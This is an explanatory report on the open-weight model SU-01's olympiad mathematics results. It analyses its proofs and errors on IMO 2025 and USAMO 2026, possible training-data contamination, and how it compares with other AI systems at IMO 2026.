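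A stricter marker might have given this proof 6 points, which would have lowered the USAMO total to 34 without changing the medal. The same deduction on the IMO would have lowered the medal to silver.

The IMO solutions also have small flaws. In the proof for Problem 3, SU-01 writes the wrong divisor several times while checking cases, although the calculations that follow use the right one. It also interrupts an estimate with "Wait, need to be precise" before completing it correctly. Neither flaw affects the argument, and an official marker might well have ignored both.

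### The human scores at the USAMO

The median score among the 340 USAMO contestants was 6, less than one complete solution is worth. According to the statistics Li and colleagues cite, a score of 26 was enough to place in the top twelve, and nobody scored above 35.

SU-01 therefore tied with the best human contestant on the USAMO, whereas 26 people scored above 35 on IMO 2025. Even its direct score of 15 was well above the USAMO median of 6. USAMO contestants had already qualified through earlier competitions, so the low median reflects a hard exam more than weak students.

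The tie shows that SU-01 can produce as many complete proofs as the best contestant, but not that it can do so under exam conditions.

### Turning a geometry problem into algebra

USAMO Problem 3 is a good example of what SU-01 does well. It starts from a triangle ABC whose angles are all less than 90°, with no two sides equal and no angle of 60°, and the circle through its three corners. The problem then builds the following figure:

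- One corner of an equilateral triangle is at B, and its other two corners are also on the circle. The line ℓ_B passes through those two corners.
- The line ℓ_C comes from C in the same way.
- Y is the point where ℓ_B meets AC, and Z is the point where ℓ_C meets AB.
- N is the midpoint of the shorter arc from B to C.

The task is to prove that two new circles touch. One passes through A, Y and Z. The other is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle formed by ℓ_B, ℓ_C and the tangent to the original circle at N.

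A contestant would usually look for equal angles and add helpful points to the diagram. SU-01 instead treats each point as a complex number. The point (x, y) becomes z = x + iy, where i² = −1, and its mirror image in the horizontal axis is z̄ = x − iy. If the original circle has radius 1 and its centre is at 0, every point u on it satisfies ū = 1/u. The line through two points u and v on the circle then has a simple equation:

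z + uv × z̄ = u + v

Setting z = u makes the left side u + uv/u, which is u + v, and the same works for v.

This equation needs only the product and the sum of the two points. Let b be the complex number for B. Turning b by 120° and by 240° gives the other two corners of the equilateral triangle, bw and bw², where w³ = 1 and 1 + w + w² = 0. Their product is b²w³ = b², and their sum is b(w + w²) = −b. The equation for ℓ_B is therefore

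z + b² × z̄ = −b

The equilateral triangle drops out, leaving only b. The equation for ℓ_C is the same with c in place of b. A tangent is the limiting case where the two points coincide, so the tangent at N is z + N² × z̄ = 2N.

SU-01 then turns the figure so that N = 1. B and C now lie at equal angles α above and below the horizontal axis, where α is the triangle's angle at A. In ordinary coordinates, the three lines are

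ℓ_B: x cos α + y sin α = −1/2

ℓ_C: x cos α − y sin α = −1/2

tangent: x = 1

Because these lines form a triangle that is symmetric about the horizontal axis, the centre of the circle inside it must be a point (p, 0). Its distance from the first two lines is p cos α + 1/2, and its distance from the tangent is 1 − p. Making these equal gives

p = 1 ÷ (2 + 2 cos α)

and the circle's radius is r = 1 − p.

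SU-01 finds the points Y and Z by solving pairs of these line equations, then uses them to find the centre and radius R of the circle through A, Y and Z. Two circles with radii R and r touch if the distance between their centres is R + r or |R − r|. After about a page of algebra, SU-01 shows that the distance always has one of these two values.

For example, if cos α = 0.6 and the triangle has angles of about 53.1° at A, 71.6° at B and 55.3° at C, then r = 0.6875 and R is about 2.833. The centres are about 3.521 apart, which is R + r, so the circles touch externally.

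Li and colleagues call this solution elegant and ingenious. Complex numbers are a standard olympiad technique, so the idea is less original than they suggest, but SU-01 chose it well and applied it without error. The method suits a language model because it replaces a diagram with algebra that one can check line by line. SU-01 had scored 0 on this problem by direct generation.

### Long routes to correct proofs

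In several other solutions, SU-01 also chooses a formal method and works through it. IMO Problem 2, for example, is another geometry problem about a line that touches a circle. SU-01 gives every point coordinates and computes the answer in 16 numbered steps. In *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, the olympiad coach Evan Chen (2025) instead compares angles and finds the point where the line touches the circle.

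This approach adds work in the sunny-line problem, where SU-01 counts points across the whole triangle and so needs a further classification of lines to finish the case of odd n.

To prove that a covering must include an edge line when n is at least 4, Chen counts only the points on the triangle's edges, of which there are 3(n − 1). A line that doesn't run along an edge can pass through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n, which is less than 3(n − 1) when n is greater than 3. The argument is short and handles odd and even n together.

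In USAMO Problem 4, a positive whole number n is "solitary" if, however one writes it as a sum a + b of whole numbers that are not negative, a or b contains the digit 1. The task is to count the solitary numbers below 10^2026. SU-01 adds a and b column by column from the right, as in school arithmetic, using only digits other than 1. For each n, it tracks whether the next column must receive a carry of 0, must receive a carry of 1, or could receive either. Counting from 0 and allowing up to i digits, it finds:

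- 1 number for which the carry must be 0
- 2^i − 1 numbers for which it must be 1
- 10^i − 2^i numbers for which it could be either

A number is solitary if the leftmost column must carry a 1, because the sum would then have too many digits. The answer is therefore 2^2026 − 1.

Chen (2026), in *USAMO 2026 Solution Notes*, gets the same answer by describing the solitary numbers. Each has exactly one 1, with only 0s and 2s to its left and only 9s to its right. Below 100 they are 1, 19 and 21. SU-01 counts these numbers without finding the pattern, so its solution explains less, but it is enough for full marks.

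### The broken tiles in IMO Problem 6

One IMO 2025 problem is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. SU-01 answered 4048, but the correct answer is 2112.

SU-01 begins by rearranging the columns so that all the empty squares lie on the diagonal. It writes that this doesn't change the number of tiles, since "the grid structure is preserved". It then correctly proves that a diagonal of empty squares in an n × n grid requires 2n − 2 tiles, which is 4048 for n = 2025.

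The mistake is in the rearrangement. A tile may cover several neighbouring columns, and if those columns move apart, the tile breaks into pieces. A 4 × 4 grid is large enough to show this. Leave the second square of row 1 empty, the fourth of row 2, the first of row 3 and the third of row 4. Five tiles, A to E, cover the rest:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
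| Row 1 | A | empty | B | B |
| Row 2 | A | C | C | empty |
| Row 3 | empty | C | C | D |
| Row 4 | E | E | empty | D |

SU-01's formula gives 2 × 4 − 2 = 6 tiles, one too many. To put the empty squares on the diagonal, the columns must go in the order 2, 4, 1, 3:

| | Column 2 | Column 4 | Column 1 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | empty | B | A | B |
| Row 2 | C | empty | A | C |
| Row 3 | C | D | empty | C |
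| Row 4 | E | D | E | empty |

Tiles B, C and E have each split in two, so the five tiles are now eight pieces. Joining neighbouring pieces can reduce these to six, but no fewer.

Chen's general formula for the smallest number of tiles is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. Both this and SU-01's formula give 2 tiles for n = 2 and 4 tiles for n = 3. They first differ on the 4 × 4 grid, so testing SU-01's formula on smaller grids would not have revealed the mistake.

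The hard part of the problem is choosing where to leave the empty squares, and SU-01's first step removed that choice. In the 4 × 4 example, the columns of the empty squares, read from the top row to the bottom, are 2, 4, 1, 3. The longest increasing sequence in this list, skipping numbers if necessary, has two numbers, such as 2 and 4. The longest decreasing one also has two, such as 4 and 1. These lengths add up to 4, and the smallest number of tiles is 4 + 4 − 3 = 5.

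On the diagonal of the large grid, the list runs from 1 to 2025. The longest increasing sequence has 2025 numbers and the longest decreasing one has 1, so their lengths add up to 2026. The same calculation gives 2025 + 2026 − 3 = 4048, which is SU-01's answer.

A good arrangement needs both lengths to be small. By the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, the product of the two lengths is at least the length of the list, 2025, so their sum is at least 45 + 45 = 90. The correct answer is 2025 + 90 − 3 = 2112.

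Turning this into a complete proof is hard. The personal solution notes *20260206 notes on imo 2025* (2026) describe finding the best arrangement but struggling to prove that no other was better, until a post on Art of Problem Solving helped. *Formalization of IMO 2025 P6 (the Matilda problem)* (lean-tom, 2026) gives a formal proof in about 4,700 lines of Lean, which also uses the Erdős–Szekeres theorem.

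The only error in SU-01's solution is the rearrangement. A checker that accepted that step would find nothing wrong with the rest, so the solution may well have passed all five of the model's own checks. Li and colleagues don't report whether it did.

### The false lemma in USAMO Problem 2

The failure on USAMO Problem 2 is very different, because SU-01 found its own mistake but couldn't fix it. In this problem, Annie has a row of powers of 2. On each turn, she replaces two neighbouring numbers with a power of 2 greater than both, until one number remains. She wins if that number is less than four times the sum of the original row. The question is whether she can always win.

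SU-01 correctly answers yes and tries to prove it by induction on the number of terms. Annie merges two equal neighbours if there are any, and otherwise merges the pair whose larger number is smallest. But merging two unequal numbers increases the sum of the row. For instance, replacing 2 and 8 with 16 adds 6. If the sum passes the next power of 2, the induction no longer gives a strong enough bound.

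To handle this case, SU-01 introduces a lemma about rows whose sum is more than 2^L but no more than 3 × 2^(L−1) − 1, where L is a whole number of at least 2. By the lemma, Annie can finish such a row with a number no greater than 2^(L+1). With L = 3, for example, any row with a sum of 9, 10 or 11 can end at 16 or less.

While trying to prove the lemma, SU-01 tests the row 2, 8, 1, whose sum is 11. Annie has two possible first moves:

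- Merging 2 and 8 gives 16, 1, which becomes at least 32.
- Merging 8 and 1 gives 2, 16, which also becomes at least 32.

She can't finish at 16, so the lemma is false, as stated in SU-01's output. Annie still wins because 32 is less than 4 × 11 = 44, so SU-01's answer to the problem doesn't change, but its proof depended on the lemma.

A little earlier, SU-01 correctly rejects a related statement but uses an invalid counterexample, the row 8, 4, 2. It gives the lowest possible result as 32, but merging 4 and 2 gives 8, 8, and merging those gives 16.

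Li and colleagues print this very long response only up to the discovery that the lemma is false. The experts gave the solution 0. A solution in this state probably didn't pass five checks in a row, so the search most likely ended without an accepted proof. The solution to IMO Problem 6, by contrast, has a clear argument and a definite ending.

Chen's notes still had no solution to this problem on 29 May 2026, more than two months after the exam, but there is a fairly short proof. Let S be the sum of the row, and let F be the power of 2 satisfying 2S ≤ F < 4S.

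1. Draw a line of length F. Going from left to right, give each number a in the row a stretch of length 2a. The stretches fit because their total length is 2S.
2. Inside each stretch, choose a block of length a that starts at a multiple of a. There is always room for one.
3. Cut the line in half, then cut each half in half, and so on. Every chosen block is one of the resulting pieces.
4. Annie works upwards from the smallest pieces. When both halves of a piece of length M contain numbers, she first reduces each half to one number, which is at most M/2. She can then replace those two numbers with M.

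The last number is therefore at most F, which is less than 4S. For the row 2, 8, 1, S is 11 and F is 32. The blocks for 2 and 8 fall in the first half of the line, and the block for 1 falls in the second. Annie therefore merges 2 and 8 into 16, then 16 and 1 into 32.

In this argument, all the merges are planned at once, whereas SU-01 chose each merge based only on neighbouring numbers. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that SU-01 is less reliable when a problem depends on a delicate strategy or on preserving a combinatorial structure.

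### Could SU-01 have seen the problems?

A model can score well on a public exam because the problems were in its training data. SU-01 works without tools, so it could have been exposed to the problems only through its own training or through the models it learned from.

| Possible source | Date | IMO 2025 (July 2025) | USAMO 2026 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, the starting model | November 2025 | Possible | No |
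| DeepSeekMath-V2, the judge | November 2025 | Possible | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the teacher | December 2025 | Possible | No |
| SU-01's own training problems | Not stated | Possible | Possible |

P1 is the least likely route for the IMO solutions. Its additional training used only physics problems, and it was built on a Qwen model whose name ends in 2507, which suggests a version from July 2025, the month of the exam. The two DeepSeek models came out four and five months after the exam, so there was time for solutions to enter their training data.

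SU-01's own data could also have included the exam. The team collected problems from Chen's website and from Art of Problem Solving. By 20 July 2025, Chen had posted all six IMO problems, with full solutions to the first five and only the answer to the sixth. The team's filter for test problems may have removed them, but how the filter worked is unknown.

SU-01 solved exactly the five problems for which Chen had posted solutions. This probably reflects the problems' difficulty rather than training on Chen's solutions, since Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's model solved the same five during the month of the contest. SU-01's approaches to Problems 1 and 2 also differ from Chen's, although its training data could have included other solutions.

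SU-01's failure on Problem 6 is also evidence against the idea that it had simply learned the published solutions to the whole exam. The correct answer, 2112, had been on Chen's website for almost ten months when SU-01 came out, and a model that had memorised it would be unlikely to have answered 4048. The failure is not direct evidence about the other five problems.

Even if an exam problem had been in SU-01's own training set, the model might not have seen a human solution, because Speciale wrote the fine-tuning examples and SU-01 wrote its own responses during reinforcement learning. But it could still have practised on the problem and been rewarded for successful attempts, which would make the test much less informative.

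The USAMO 2026 problems could have entered the model only through SU-01's own training data. The team would have had to collect the problems, train the model and run the tests in the roughly two months between the exam and the release, so it probably chose most of its training problems before the exam. A date for the training data would show whether it did.

The scores show no sign that SU-01 relied on familiar problems. If it had relied on having seen the IMO, it should have done worse on the newer USAMO, relative to the medal lines. Instead it did better, both by direct generation and with test-time scaling. The comparison is rough because the two exams had different contestants.

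The USAMO result is good evidence that SU-01 can solve new olympiad problems, though the exact score is somewhat uncertain because the team arranged its own marking. Testing the model on a contest held after its release, such as IMO 2026, would remove the remaining doubt about whether it had seen the problems in training.

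## From release to December 2026

Shanghai AI Laboratory released SU-01's weights and code in May 2026, but not its training data. No outside group seems to have published a test of the model. Two months after the release, two much larger Chinese systems got full marks at IMO 2026 under official marking. No one seems to have tried SU-01 on those problems, but a general-purpose model of about the same size scored 16 out of 42 on them in a private test.

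### Weights and code, but no data

The weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification and commercial use. The code is on GitHub. According to the model card, *SU-01*, the code includes the test-time loop, a script for each of the three training stages and a program for scoring final-answer tests. The card lists no program for marking proofs, so a group that reran the olympiad problems would have to find its own markers.

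The card doesn't list the training data either. To repeat the training, another group would have to collect problems from the same websites and books, have Speciale write new responses, and set up its own server for the proof judge. If the new model did worse, the cause could be the recipe or the data. A public list of the training problems would also have let outsiders check whether the IMO 2025 problems were among them.

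Volunteers soon converted the weights for ordinary computers. mlx-community's *Simplified Reasoning SU-01* includes a version for Apple computers that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. This cuts the memory needed from about 60 gigabytes to about 15, which a well-equipped laptop has. *SU 01 GGUF*, a conversion to another common format for home computers, lists the original model's scores. Compressed versions may not match them, because rounding the parameters slightly changes the token probabilities, and small errors could add up over a proof of 100,000 tokens.

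### Reception and related work

The paper by Li and colleagues got 129 upvotes on Hugging Face's page for new papers. ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, also lists the paper for 2026, but it is unclear whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop. A workshop seems more likely, because the main conference usually closes submissions around the end of January, and the listed abstract includes results on the USAMO held in March.

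All of SU-01's known scores come from the team that built it. The model doesn't seem to appear on MathArena, the project that tested commercial models on IMO 2025, and no later paper seems to reuse its weights or training recipe.

The closest later work comes from NVIDIA. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two models specialised for proofs, both trained from Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active for each token. The team trained one on 414,890 examples of writing, repairing and checking proofs, and the other by reinforcement learning with a proof reward modelled on DeepSeekMath-V2's.

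These ingredients are much like SU-01's, but both teams built on DeepSeekMath-V2, so NVIDIA didn't necessarily borrow anything from SU-01. In their review of earlier work, Moshkov and colleagues use NVIDIA's own Nemotron-Cascade 2 as their example of a compact proof model.

The SU-01 team discarded every training example over 8,192 tokens, while NVIDIA fine-tuned on sequences of up to about 426,000 tokens, long enough to include complete searches by its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This took 512 GPUs, compared with 8 for SU-01's fine-tuning, though much of the difference comes from model size. NVIDIA also released its training data and the proofs it submitted to the IMO.

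### Official marks at IMO 2026

IMO 2026 took place in Shanghai in July. The gold line was 29 points, and seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. At least three AI systems received marks from the IMO's own graders:

| System | Developer | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celia | Huawei | Possibly 505B-A18B | 42 |
| dots-note-3.0 | Xiaohongshu | Probably 280B-A16B | 42 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra system | NVIDIA | 550B-A55B, three versions | 30 |

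After the human contestants had taken the exam, the companies got the problems and had to submit solutions within a time limit, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu, which runs the social network RedNote, said the rules prohibited any human help during the test.

The sizes of the two perfect scorers are uncertain. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (by the journalist Richard Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest of three models in the dots3 family, still in beta, with an open release promised. Dots-studio's open preview, *dots3-note-prev*, is also the lightest of that family and has 280 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. It is probably a version of the contest model, but its model card contains no claim about the IMO.

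The evidence for Celia, known in Chinese as Xiaoyi, is weaker. Daily News' unsigned article *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* links it to Huawei's open model openPangu 2.0 Pro. AI-Radar's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0* confirms that the model has 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, but does not confirm its link to Celia.

If these sizes are right, the two systems had only five or six times as many active parameters as SU-01, though nine and seventeen times as many in total. How much they searched could matter just as much, but the news reports give no figures for it.

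### NVIDIA's search and the models' blind spot

NVIDIA's system is much better documented. It worked in ordinary language without tools, as SU-01 does, but searched far more widely:

1. Three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, the original and the two specialists, wrote 384 proofs of each problem. They worked from eight sets of instructions, which suggested different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or looking for counterexamples.
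2. The two specialists checked each proof eight times each. A proof passed only if all 16 checks gave it the top score.
3. If no proof passed, the system took up to 16 of the best ones, added the criticisms and wrote 192 revisions. It could do this until it had completed eight rounds.
4. The three versions marked each finalist 48 times in total, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

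NVIDIA's system solved Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and got one point each on Problems 3 and 6, finishing one point above the gold line. The competition run generated about 2.31 billion tokens. SU-01's loop can use up to about 35 million tokens per problem, or 210 million on a whole exam, and each token takes about one-eighteenth as much computation as a token from NVIDIA's system. By this rough count, NVIDIA used about 200 times SU-01's maximum computation for an exam. Even the 707 million tokens it took to find the submitted proofs required about 60 times that maximum.

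NVIDIA's checkers and a separate jury of models both gave the submission about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where both sets of models gave too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that the models share a blind spot.

Two points is a small error for a whole exam, but the models gave these two problems about four points in total, twice the official mark. SU-01 faces the same risk of overrating proofs, because it was trained with a model judge and determines when its own proofs are finished.

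NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline. After nearly eight and a half hours, the search found a better solution to Problem 6, and independent mathematicians gave it 4 points out of 7. The extra time did not improve the result on Problem 3.

### Private tests with other markers

Several more perfect scores came from tests that the IMO did not mark. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. According to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul (2026), agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked all the answers, including those from Anthropic's own model.

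Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi K3, got 42 points from Das but only 35 in Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested eight models:

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 35 |
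| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 30 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 30 |
| GLM 5.2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Human median | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 16 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs blind to which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Cline ran each model several times and kept its best score on each problem, so the totals are probably higher than a single attempt would produce.

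The software around a model can also greatly change its score. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares five models on the same problems, each in its maker's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, an agent system for long tasks. A different frontier model checked each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the checks. With AutoFyn, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points, while GLM 5.2 rose from 20.7 to 32.0. GLM's gain of 11.3 points is close to the 14 that SU-01 gained from its own loop on IMO 2025. Even with AutoFyn, no model below the top tier solved Problem 3.

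By October, an open-weight model could solve the whole exam under a stricter test. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 each solved formal versions of all six problems, with no partial credit. Both used a workflow that repeatedly solves, reviews and verifies, and keeps notes between sessions. With the same workflow, each also scored 30 out of 30 on IPhO 2026. SU-01's best IPhO result was 25.3 out of 30, on the 2024 exam.

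### A small model on the 2026 problems

The nearest substitute for a test of SU-01 is Cline's result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model matched the human median of 16 points, but it solved only Problem 1 and earned the other nine points as partial credit. It got 2 points on Problem 4, where the median contestant got full marks.

SU-01 would probably do better, because its ProofBench score is more than twice Qwen's. It would also use its checking and repair loop, whereas Cline only asked each model to submit its strongest complete solution.

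Gold is much less certain. The 2026 gold cutoff was six points lower than in 2025, but most models could not solve Problems 3 and 6. A small model would therefore most likely need complete proofs of the other four problems and one more point. NVIDIA's system did roughly that.

The three models that scored 30 points in Cline's test solved three problems and got the rest of their points from partial credit. SU-01's markers gave only scores of 0, 1, 6 or 7. If they had rounded those partial marks down to 1, each of the three models would have scored 24, well short of gold.

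### Intern-S2 and the Ghys conjecture

In October 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory announced that mathematicians had used another of its models, Intern-S2, to prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture. The French mathematician Étienne Ghys proposed the conjecture in 1995. It concerns whether the behaviour of a chaotic dynamical system, in which tiny initial differences grow quickly, can determine the system's geometric type.

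Xu Disheng, a professor at Great Bay University, led the work. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model* (2026), he visited the laboratory in 2025 and formed a team that began joint research on training the model at the start of 2026. Intern-S2 started exploring the conjecture in August and produced thousands of pages of derivations. Xu and his partners corrected its mistakes and gave it many rounds of feedback until they had a proof.

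Global Times reports that the model searched the literature, broke the problem into parts, followed several lines of proof at once and checked the steps. The mathematicians set the direction and judged which approaches were worth pursuing. Two teams at Peking University then formally verified the proof with their own framework, SHEAF. The paper and the formal code are public.

This problem was much harder than any in an olympiad, but experts steered the search throughout. SU-01 worked alone on its exam problems, so the two results measure different things.

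Neither news report mentions SU-01, and there is no documented link between the methods. Intern-S2 explored, checked and revised its arguments, as many other proof-writing systems do. The laboratory describes its approach to the Ghys proof as "general-specialized fusion". Li and colleagues call theirs a "specializable-generalist" view, meaning they give a broadly capable model expert training while trying to keep its general skills. The similar wording suggests a common outlook within the laboratory, but it is not evidence that Intern-S2 used SU-01's data, training order or rewards.

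### Olympiad scores in late 2026

By December 2026, an olympiad gold was no longer the most AI could achieve in mathematics. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro had proved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes them as low-hanging fruit, and one had already appeared in a 2012 Chinese IMO team selection test. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which it said had taken 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, and in October it released 722 mathematical manuscripts, as Yicai Global reports. Compared with these results, a gold-level score from a small model mainly shows how cheap a once exceptional ability has become. SU-01 matched the best AI scores of July 2025 ten months later, with about 3 billion active parameters. Low cost alone was no longer unusual either, since DeepSeek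 V4 Flash, with no special olympiad training, passed the 2026 gold line in Cline's test for 12 cents. But that model has 284 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as SU-01, so SU-01's result still shows how much olympiad skill fits into a model that can run on a single large GPU.
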